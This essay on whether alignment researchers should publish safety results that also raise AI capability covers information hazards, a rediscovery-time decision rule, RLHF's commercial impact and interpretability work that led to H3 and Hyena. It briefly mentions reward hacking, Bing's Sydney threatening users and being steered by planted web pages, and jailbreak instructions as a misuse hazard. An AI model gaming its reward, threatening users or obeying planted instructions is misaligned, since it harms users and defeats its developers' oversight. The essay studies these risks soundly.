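# How alignment researchers should disclose safety results that also make AI more capable

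## What a dual-use safety result is, and the choices its author has

AI safety research aims to reduce harm from AI systems, whether through accident, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. Alignment research is the part that aims to make systems do what their developers and users want. Safety researchers mostly publish what they find, as other scientists do. Some of their findings also help others build more capable or cheaper systems, so publishing them has drawbacks as well as benefits.

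In an invented case, a small safety team wants a language model to make fewer false statements. Having people or a second model check every answer is expensive, so the team instead measures a pattern of activity inside the model that tracks how unsure the model is of a claim. During training, the team rewards answers for which this pattern indicates low uncertainty. False statements fall by half. The team then notices that fine-tuning, the shorter round of training after a model's long initial one, now needs 15% less computing power.

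The team and its numbers are made up, but the method closely resembles one in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which used a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. A larger model with web search labelled claims as supported or false, and the researchers trained probes (small readout networks) to predict those labels from the first model's internal activity. The probes' predictions then served as the reward. With the full system running, false claims fell by 58%. Only 10 of those points came from the model itself becoming more accurate; 35 came from the effect of inserting corrections while the model was still writing, and 13 from errors that the corrections fixed. Grading a correction with a probe cost about a ninetieth as much as grading it with the larger model. That saving applies to grading, not to training as a whole, so the 15% is still made up.

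The invented finding is a *dual-use safety result*, which is a finding made to reduce AI risk that also shows how to make AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. *Capability* here means what a system can do, measured by its performance on tasks. A *capability externality* is the capability others gain from research published for safety reasons.

"Dual-use" has other meanings, and Steiner (2023), in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, complained that people conflate them. Nuclear technology is dual-use because it can serve a power station or a bomb. Alignment researchers often apply the word to anything that advances both alignment and capability, which is close to the definition above. Steiner instead calls a technology dual-use if it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies. On that view, a method that makes existing products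 5% better is less worrying than one that gives AI systems a new ability. Some overlap between alignment and capability is unavoidable, since a model that does what people want is worth more money. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, began as alignment work and became a commercial method.

### Recipe, hint, proof of possibility

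A rival developer could get the 15% saving from a *recipe* that is ready to run next week: the code, the layers to read and the training settings. A *hint* about where to look gives less, perhaps only the remark that a model's own uncertainty makes a good reward. A *proof of possibility* gives the least. It is the news that somebody cut the cost of fine-tuning while making a model more accurate, from which the rival learns that a search will probably find something.

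All of these are examples of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named an *information hazard*, or infohazard, which is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from general ideas, and distinguishes both from drawing attention to something already known. A recipe is roughly a data hazard, and a hint is often an attention hazard. Bostrom grouped proof of possibility with ideas. For example, a demonstration that a nuclear bomb works makes others more likely to try to build one.

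A strong laboratory may need only the hint, so the recipe is not always the most dangerous thing to disclose. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to guard. A training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to steal, while some of the most important ideas in the field could leak through an overheard phone call. Outsiders can infer others from a product's behaviour. How much a recipient can do with an insight still depends on their computing power, data and engineers.

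AI agents have probably made hints more valuable by making them easier to follow up. The mathematician Terence Tao, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it first. Tao was writing about mathematics, where an agent can start work at once, whereas a rival with a hint about training methods still has to pay for experiments.

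### Two hazards that are easy to confuse with this one

Some safety results help people misuse a model that already exists. For example, instructions for getting past a model's safeguards don't make any model more capable, but they give a malicious user more of what the model can already do. Alignment methods can also be misused. According to *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a position paper, techniques designed to prevent harmful output also suit censorship and manipulation. The invented method has the same problem, since a propagandist could reverse the reward and train a model towards falsehood. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of whether its technique helps malicious or irresponsible users.

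The other hazard is that the paper may become training data. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a future model may learn from published safety research how people test and monitor it. It may also absorb the expectation that AI systems misbehave, which the researcher Alex Turner named "self-fulfilling misalignment". The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) rightly lists this hazard separately from capability gains and the details of successful attacks, because the remedies differ. Developers can filter training data, though imperfectly, but filtering doesn't stop a rival engineer from reading the paper. Turner also doubted that researchers' silence would make much difference when the training data contains trillions of other words.

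### The options, and which of them an author can undo

The choice is wider than publishing or keeping quiet. For the invented result it looks like this:

| Option | What others receive | What the author can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | The paper, code and settings | Almost nothing: copies and memories remain |
| Publish in part | The fall in false statements, without the code or the saving | Can add the rest, cannot take back the hint |
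| Delay | Nothing until a chosen date | Can move the date until it arrives |
| Share with a few | The full result, on conditions | Can admit more people, cannot make anyone forget |
| Withhold | Nothing | Can switch to any other option while the secret holds |

Partial publication can take many forms, because an author can release the basic insight, detailed results, code, data or a trained model separately. The author can also choose how widely to share them. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) ordered the usual venues by reach, from a private document among trusted colleagues, through a specialist forum and a public preprint, to a major conference. They added that one widely shared social media thread can carry a forum post to everybody. Some organisations set levels of release in advance, as a disclosure ladder, with rules for choosing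 among them.

Hobbhahn and Chan advised caution by default because nobody can unpublish a result. But delay also does harm that can't be undone, because other developers' models go on making false statements in the meantime. Steiner also warned that hoarded secrets lose value quickly. Steiner thought researchers should mostly avoid work whose results would be bad for others to know, and that a surprise along the way is one of the few good reasons to finish research and then not publish it. The invented team has that reason, because it was not looking for a way to save compute. Bostrom pointed out that secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

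### A simple decision rule

Let *B* be the safety benefit of publishing and *G* the size of the capability gain. Let *T* be the *rediscovery time*, meaning how long others would take to find the same result if the author did not publish it. Then publish if

*B* > *G* × *T*

Time matters because publication brings forward a capability gain that the world would eventually have had anyway. For the invented result, *G* is 15 (the percentage saved) and *T* is in months, so the harm from publishing is measured in percent-months. *B* has to be in the same unit, so the team must answer an awkward question: for how many months would it let every competitor have the saving in return for the safety benefit? If the answer is eight, *B* = 15 × 8 = 120.

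If others would find the method in 2 months, the harm from publishing is 15 × 2 = 30, well under the benefit of 120, and the team should publish. If they would take 24 months, the harm is 15 × 24 = 360, and the team should not publish yet. The answer changes at a rediscovery time of *B*/*G*, which is 8 months. The two cases differ only in how soon others would find the method. In the second case, 8 months of the rediscovery time remain after 16 months, and from then on the comparison favours publishing if the benefit has held up and the estimate was right.

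There is a catch. Whoever rediscovers the method gets the safety benefit too, so part of *B* ought to grow with *T* just as the cost does. Split it into a fixed part *F*, such as outside researchers finding the method's faults, and a part *b* for each month in which other developers' models are more truthful than they would have been. The rule becomes

*F* + *bT* > *GT*, or equally *F* > (*G* − *b*) × *T*

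If the fixed part of the benefit stays at 120 and *b* is 5, publishing has a benefit of 130 and a harm of 30 when rediscovery would take 2 months, and a benefit of 240 and a harm of 360 when it would take 24. The better choice still changes from publishing to withholding, now at 12 months. But if *b* is at least as large as *G*, publishing is better however long rediscovery would take. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* proposes a rule close to this special case, which judges work by how much alignment progress it brings per unit of capability progress.

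The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are guesses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that an insight stays useful for anywhere from weeks to years, depending on how soon someone else finds it or something better replaces it. Rediscovery times may be shrinking. In 2026, Scientific American reported on two quantum cryptography papers that appeared almost simultaneously after separate researchers used the same AI model to work on the same question. A team that assumed 24 months out of habit should reconsider that estimate.

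Estimates of *G* are no more certain. In the discussion under Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one reader argued that so many people work on capability and so few on interpretability (the study of what a network's internal computations do) that publishing must help safety in relative terms. Another replied that it is "all one tech tree", because understanding a network well enough to align it means understanding it well enough to improve it. Head counts are also misleading here, because the relevant groups can be small. Steiner counted only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at one large conference in 2022, so one good paper is a fiftieth of the subfield, and he guessed that effectively only about ten people were doing work relevant to very powerful AI. Hobbhahn and Chan expected a few findings to account for most of the effect, so five minor papers that did no harm are weak evidence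 that a major sixth will be harmless.

### When publication helps attackers, and when defenders

The rule treats "others" as a single group. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) distinguished attackers, who would use a finding to do harm, from defenders, who would use it to prevent harm, and asked which group publication helps more.

For attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe first considered *counterfactual possession*, which is whether the attacker would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from other attackers. They then considered whether attackers could use it, which depends on whether they would read and understand the work, whether it contains everything they need, and whether they could adapt a defensive method for attack. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the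 finding but not skilled enough to make it. For the 15% saving, a mid-sized company with plenty of chips and no interpretability team fits this description better than the largest laboratories, which would soon find the saving themselves, or a hobbyist with no hardware. Releasing code extends the zone to less skilled people, who could not have built the method from a description.

Defenders, too, may already know about the problem or be unable to act on it. Otherwise, the value of disclosure to them depends on how many people will work on a fix once they hear of the problem, whether a good fix exists, and how much time and money it takes to get it to everybody who needs it.

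Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to take, and leave out the common argument that their own paper makes no difference because another group will soon publish the same thing. This conflicts with the obvious way of using *T*. If the invented team's 2 months is based on a second safety group that already has a draft, each group can use the other as a reason to publish, and both will, though they could have agreed to wait. The case differs for a rival company two months from making the discovery itself, because no agreement among safety researchers would delay it.

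Their warning about software security follows from their point about fixes. People who find a software flaw commonly tell the maker first and publish later, often under a 90-day rule. Publication tends to help defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. Few other fields have these advantages. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, the only complete remedy was to replace master-keyed locks by hand all over the world, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible.

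Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse exploited weaknesses that, like flaws in physical locks, are hard to fix. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects machine-made speech helps only if someone can afford to run it on ordinary calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not weigh the wider benefits of open science in reaching this conclusion.

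The framework mainly addresses deliberate misuse, but the company that takes the 15% saving means no harm. An appendix extends the framework to careless users and adds that researchers can hold a paper back until they have repaired the technology itself, as they can with software flaws. A cheaper way to train has no defect to repair, so delaying its publication helps only if safety researchers have a use for the extra time.

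## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the dispute over its effects

RLHF is probably the most disputed dual-use safety result. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017 as a way to give AI systems the goals their designers intended. Five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and by early 2023 alignment researchers were arguing in public about how much RLHF had sped up AI development.

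### How RLHF works

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. A model that predicts text well doesn't necessarily do what a user asks, and RLHF uses people's judgements to narrow the gap. People see two or more outputs for the same request and choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. It gives each output a score *r*, and the chance that a person prefers output *A* to output *B* depends on the difference between the scores:

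P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*B*) − *r*(*A*)))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that *A* is chosen is 50%. It rises to 73% if *A* is one point ahead and 88% if *A* is two points ahead. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The language model then writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a modest number of human choices can guide a long training run. The drawback is that the reward model only estimates what people like. With enough training, a language model tends to find bad answers that score well, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point, so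 that training maximises

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log [π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the current model answers request *x* with *y*, π₀ is the same probability before reinforcement learning began, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. An answer that has become 20 times as likely loses about 3*β* points.

### Why alignment researchers developed it

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. For a robot that scrambles eggs, for example, a programmer could write a reward based on the robot's sensors, but it would capture the task only roughly, and the robot might earn it without doing what anyone wanted. They connected this difficulty with the wider worry that AI systems will pursue objectives at odds with human values. They also noted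 on the first page that solving it would widen the uses of reinforcement learning, which is a capability benefit.

In their experiments, contractors watched pairs of clips from Atari games and simulated robots, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. With less than five hours of this feedback, the system learned most of the tasks without seeing the real score. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody knew how to write a reward. People judged under 1% of what the system did.

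Christiano and colleagues credited several earlier groups with the basic idea, including two from 2012 whose approach they followed closely, but those groups had worked on much simpler problems. The paper's main contribution was to show that the idea worked with modern neural networks, using a practical amount of human time. In the previous section's terms, the paper was largely a proof of possibility, but it also gave a usable recipe.

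Christiano later said he had wanted such a proof because most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, and so took no interest in the problems that would remain once it worked. The main problem is how to supervise a system whose work people can't easily judge. Proposals for solving it, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, needed RLHF as a component.

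### InstructGPT

The move to language models took longer than Christiano had planned. A prototype in 2017 looked unpromising, and OpenAI didn't finish its first language project with RLHF until 2019. In March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed RLHF's commercial value by applying it to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. The largest version of GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network, but it was bad at following instructions. For example, when a user asked in French for a story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories.

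The team hired about 40 contractors who passed a screening test. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these with supervised learning, in which a model learns to copy examples. This training set had about 13,000 prompts. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The team trained the reward model on those comparisons, then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The team tested the finished models, named InstructGPT, on prompts from customers whose data they had not trained on.

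Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where a model should use only the text it is given, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

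The supervised step and the reinforcement learning together used only 1.8% as much computing power as pretraining GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the supervised step 4.9, and the reinforcement learning 60. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second.

This was a shortcut because the familiar way to get a more useful model was to build a bigger one. A model with 135 times as many parameters needs roughly 135 times the computing power to train on the same text, and more to produce each answer. Ouyang and colleagues reported that RLHF did more for helpfulness than a hundredfold increase in size, and concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. They meant this as an argument for alignment research, but it gives a company with no interest in safety an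 equally good reason to use RLHF. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a note by an outside researcher, made this point soon after the paper came out: "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested".

However, RLHF had not given the small model the large one's knowledge. Contractors were judging how well an answer served the request. On some standard tests of reading and translation, RLHF at first made GPT-3 worse. The team called this loss an "alignment tax" and removed most of it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. RLHF mostly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. That is still a capability gain on the tasks customers cared about, but it is weak evidence that RLHF brought new and more dangerous abilities closer.

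### The argument of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. That month Christiano, who had left OpenAI two years earlier, published a defence of his RLHF work. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because supervised training on good examples worked nearly as well and developers had other ways to fix obvious faults. He added that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would have developed it anyway. He expected safety research to account for only a small share of progress in capability. He also doubted that delay was worth much, because he thought people who underestimated AI for longer would invest faster once they noticed their mistake.

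Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much alignment research appears, disagreed with nearly all of this. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to it. In his view, ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, which advanced AI capability as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have.

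Habryka also doubted that others would have done the same work soon. Well over two years had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the only other company he could name that had built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who would have done this or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman had safety motives too, so his interest did not show what companies without such motives would have done. DeepMind had trained a chatbot with RLHF by September 2022, but that is not an independent case either, because DeepMind researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper and the leader of OpenAI's first language project with RLHF had since moved to DeepMind. Habryka had the better evidence on this point, which suggests that companies outside this circle were slow to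 adopt a method that had been public for five years and would have been slower still to invent it.

He also criticized how alignment researchers had reasoned beforehand. As he remembered it, Christiano had argued that if the lack of RLHF were holding back commercial products, people focused on capability would already be working on it, and they weren't. In 2023, Christiano's position was that his team had done the work before it mattered commercially, and that others would have done it once it did. An author estimating rediscovery time today can easily make the same inference from other people's lack of interest, though it probably misled researchers in the case of RLHF.

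The two men disagreed less about the numbers than it first appeared. Christiano initially called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but he was using a narrower definition of AI investment. Habryka counted all spending, including internal spending at companies such as Google and Microsoft, and estimated the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion. An extra $10 billion would raise that total by 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. He guessed that such an increase would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks.

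Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT would go towards AGI more directly than most AI investment does, making it perhaps three to five times as harmful per dollar. He also saw some chance that the race between companies would have much larger effects. He worried most about the number of companies joining in, which he thought would make regulation harder.

Both ranges are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least 4 to 8 weeks by his estimate. Half of Christiano's range is half a week to 2 weeks, but he would have given RLHF a smaller share. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 accounted for a few days. Nobody can check these figures, but even the highest is small compared with the years people usually have in mind when they discuss slowing AI down.

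### Would supervised training have done as well?

InstructGPT compares supervised training and RLHF directly. The supervised version was clearly better than GPT-3 with a good prompt, but contractors preferred the RLHF version to the supervised one 73% of the time. Under the reward model's formula, which converts win rates into differences in score, that 73% corresponds to a lead of about 1.0 points, and the 85% win rate over plain GPT-3 to about 1.7. By this rough calculation, reinforcement learning supplied more than half of the total improvement. A supervised model trained on many more than 13,000 examples might have done better, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that supervised training works "nearly as well".

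Christiano relied on a comparison of two later models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained the first by supervised learning, apparently on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, and the second by reinforcement learning against a reward model. It released the second only days before ChatGPT. In the side-by-side comparisons Christiano had seen, text-davinci-003 was modestly better. This supports his view, with two reservations. First, OpenAI warned that its models might differ in training data as well as method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Second, text-davinci-002 also depended on people rating a model's outputs, so it is a poor guide to what companies would have built if nobody had studied human feedback.

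In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The bot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took this as a natural experiment in which RLHF had produced ChatGPT and the next best method had produced a product that a company could hardly sell. Others pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, a fault they hadn't seen in text-davinci-002 or Google's LaMDA, neither of which used RLHF, so Microsoft's training data may simply have been poor. Sydney could also search the web, and users tried to influence it by planting pages for it to find. The case is weak evidence about the effects of RLHF because it involves so many other differences and relies on a guess about how Microsoft trained the model.

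The episode did expose a weakness in Christiano's comparison. Ratings on ordinary requests measure average quality, but a large company deciding whether to launch a chatbot also cares about the rare answer that ends up in the newspapers. RLHF could add little to average quality and still determine whether the company launches. A lecture from the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* likewise describes the changes in ChatGPT as better format, better style and a product people could use every day. Habryka was probably right that RLHF was worth a lot commercially in 2022. His claim that it explains most of ChatGPT's success is weaker, because the free chat window and a better underlying model reached the public at the same time.

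### AI feedback, checkable tasks and RLHF's place today

RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human labels about harm with around ten written principles. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model criticised each answer against one of the principles and rewrote it, and the team fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. An AI judge then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. The team trained the reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on human labels for harm.

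Bai and colleagues had several safety motives. They wanted to use AI to help supervise systems that may one day exceed human ability, to make training goals readable to people, and to stop the evasive refusals that their own crowdworkers had been rewarding. But another stated aim was to save the time it takes to collect new human labels whenever the objective changes, and developers can use that saving for any objective. The team released its principles and prompts with the paper, so other developers could follow the method.

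Human preferences still play a part in training. Anthropic's September 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes training aimed at the values in a written constitution, but also lists choosing between outputs among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

The largest recent gains in reasoning and coding, however, have come from rewards that a computer can check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards (2026)* describes replacing the reward model with a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs a piece of code. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason at length in this way, with no human preference data for that step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* calls the approach dominant for reasoning models and for agents, which carry out tasks on their own. *What Broke & Why (2026)* explains that the check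 takes almost no compute to run and is hard to game as long as passing it is the actual goal. The same guide reserves learned reward models for questions that no program can decide, such as whether an answer is helpful. For some of these questions, developers can now use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge applies one by one, although *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough (2026)* notes that this makes training depend heavily on the judge.

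*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, gives an idea of how much RLHF still adds. The team trained an openly available model in eight stages and put RLHF last, because its reward is the easiest to game and a short exposure limits the damage. They collected no new human labels and used a reward model that anyone can download. The final stage raised the model's win rate against an older model, as judged by an AI, from 83% to 89% on hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests they tracked during that stage moved by at most 1.3 points. Instruction following, the skill for which RLHF became known in 2022, was trained in an earlier stage with a rubric and an AI judge, which added 14 to 25 points on the two harder instruction-following tests.

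RLHF today makes a model more pleasant to use but adds little to its test scores. It may have had a larger indirect effect on capabilities. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses much the same training loop as RLHF with a different source of reward, and Chang and colleagues run both on the same software. OpenAI's early RLHF team had to build a lot of infrastructure for training language models this way. If that work led to reasoning models sooner, then RLHF's capability externality is larger than the 2023 estimates, which dealt with ChatGPT and the investment that followed it. But reinforcement learning is much older than RLHF, and a company that wanted a model to pass coding tests could have rewarded it for passing them without developing RLHF first.

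### What a delay could have changed

Withholding the 2017 paper would have required OpenAI and DeepMind to agree, and it would have made little difference to capability for the first few years. Language models were then too weak to benefit much from RLHF, as that year's failed prototype suggests. To slow AI, the two labs would have had to withhold the paper until after GPT-3 arrived in 2020, and OpenAI would also have had to refrain from using RLHF on its own model. But Habryka's evidence suggests that companies outside the original group might have taken several years to find RLHF, so a long delay in publication could have slowed AI meaningfully.

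Alignment research would have lost a public demonstration that human judgement was practical as a training signal, and Constitutional AI and later work on AI-assisted supervision built directly on that demonstration. It would also have had fewer realistic failures to study, since reward hacking is easier to investigate in a system that has a learned reward. But Christiano gave a good reason to think the loss would have been modest. Most of the follow-up work he had hoped for did not succeed even with GPT-3, and it needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could have spent those years on questions that small models can answer and taken up RLHF once somebody else had built it, though nobody could have been sure of that in 2017.

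In 2022 the InstructGPT paper mattered less than the product launch. OpenAI was already offering InstructGPT models to customers when the paper appeared, and it could have launched ChatGPT without publishing how it worked. The estimates of 1 to 4 and 8 to 16 weeks therefore measure the effect of a product launch, not of publication. Keeping the paper secret would mainly have slowed the companies that tried to catch up after November 2022. They would have known from ChatGPT that a much better assistant was possible, but would have had to work out for themselves how many comparisons to collect, how to limit reward hacking and how large a reward model to use. Anthropic and DeepMind already knew most of this.

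Outside researchers would have lost the paper's account of the problems RLHF had not fixed. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, that InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, and that it produced far more toxic text than GPT-3 when a user asked for it. OpenAI could have published those findings and held back the training details. It would still have had to decide whether to publish the comparison between the 1.3-billion and 175-billion-parameter models, which was both the best evidence that alignment was affordable and the strongest hint to competitors.

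## Interpretability findings that guided the design of new models

In 2022, a group based at Stanford used a safety paper about one small mechanism inside language models to design a new kind of model that needed less compute to run on long texts. Such benefits are harder to foresee from interpretability than from RLHF, which is a way of training models and so might help a company build a better product. Interpretability looks safer to publish because taking a finished network apart doesn't improve it.

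### Induction heads

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of them are Transformers, whose central operation is attention. At each token, attention draws information from the relevant earlier tokens. Many small units called heads do this in parallel. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied heads that continue a repeated pattern.

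Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An induction head makes "sat" more likely to come next, because "sat" followed "cat" the first time. In general form:

[A] [B] … [A] → [B]

Two attention heads in different layers work together to repeat a pattern from earlier in the text. The first copies information about each token into the token after it, so if the text contains "cat sat", the network's record for "sat" shows that "cat" came before it. When "cat" appears again, the second head looks for a token that followed "cat", finds "sat" and copies it. This works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence, so the model doesn't rely on a memorised list of common phrases.

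Olsson and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had a safety motive. They hoped that people who could reverse-engineer a model's computations would be better at fixing its present faults and anticipating later ones. They proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, for example by picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In 34 Transformers that they followed through training, induction heads formed just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of their in-context learning.

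The evidence for large models was only correlational. Later work supports the claim for somewhat bigger models on a narrow task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that disabling every induction head in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters made their predictions of artificial sequences no better than chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance.

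The 2022 paper contained no advice on building a better model. It did identify an ability that any replacement for attention would probably need.

### From a circuit to a test, and from the test to a new layer

People wanted a replacement because attention is expensive on long texts. It compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length, *N*. A state-space model instead carries a memory of fixed size from one token to the next:

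*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ + **D***u*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the current input, *x*ᵢ the memory and *y*ᵢ the output, and the four matrices hold numbers that are mostly learned in training. To write the next token, the model needs only its current memory, so the computation per token doesn't rise as the text gets longer. In training, a Fourier transform can process a text of *N* tokens in roughly *N* log *N* steps. *N*² is about 100 times as large as *N* log₂ *N* at 1,024 tokens, and 4,096 times as large at 65,536 tokens. The actual speedup over attention is much smaller, because chips and software suit attention well.

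State-space models were worse than Transformers at language, however, and Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, wanted to know why. They used two artificial tests and justified them by citing the argument of Olsson and colleagues that these skills underlie in-context learning. The first, named after induction heads, places a special token somewhere in a sequence of 30 and repeats it at the end, and the model must produce whatever followed it the first time. The second, associative recall, has several pairs to remember. Given

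a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a

the correct next token is 2.

Two existing state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs lacked the ability to remember a token that comes after a particular event and to compare tokens from different places in the text. Their new layer, H3, was built to do both. One memory shifts its contents by one place at every step, so it always holds the most recent tokens. A second memory can hold something for the rest of the text. H3 compares tokens by multiplying signals together.

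In the example above, the shifting memory still holds "a" when the model reads "2". The first multiplication lets a value through only if "a" came just before it, so "2" passes into the long-term memory. When "a" appears again at the end, a second multiplication compares it with the stored key and releases the "2". This is close to what an induction head does, but without comparing every pair of tokens.

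| Design | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

The test scores are for tiny two-layer models, and the perplexities are for models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. H3 closed most of the gap with attention. The tests are an imperfect guide, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tests but predicted real text slightly better.

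A hybrid with two attention layers and ten H3 layers reached a perplexity of 19.6, one point lower (better) than the Transformer. A hybrid of attention and Gated State Spaces did almost as well, at 19.8. Once a model has two attention layers to handle recall, designing the other layers to pass recall tests apparently adds little. At 1.3 billion parameters, an H3 hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer of similar size.

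### Hyena and a harder test

Two months after H3, some of the same researchers generalised it in *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023). They again cited interpretability research as the basis for their tests, which they made harder by using longer sequences and more kinds of token. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, their Hyena layer recalled the right answer 97.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for H3.

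A 355-million-parameter Hyena model, which uses no attention, nearly matched a Transformer of the same size on ordinary text, with a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1, and needed 18% less computing power to train. At the next size down, the saving was under 1%. Hyena ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens and twice as fast at 8,000, but was no faster on texts of 4,000 tokens or fewer.

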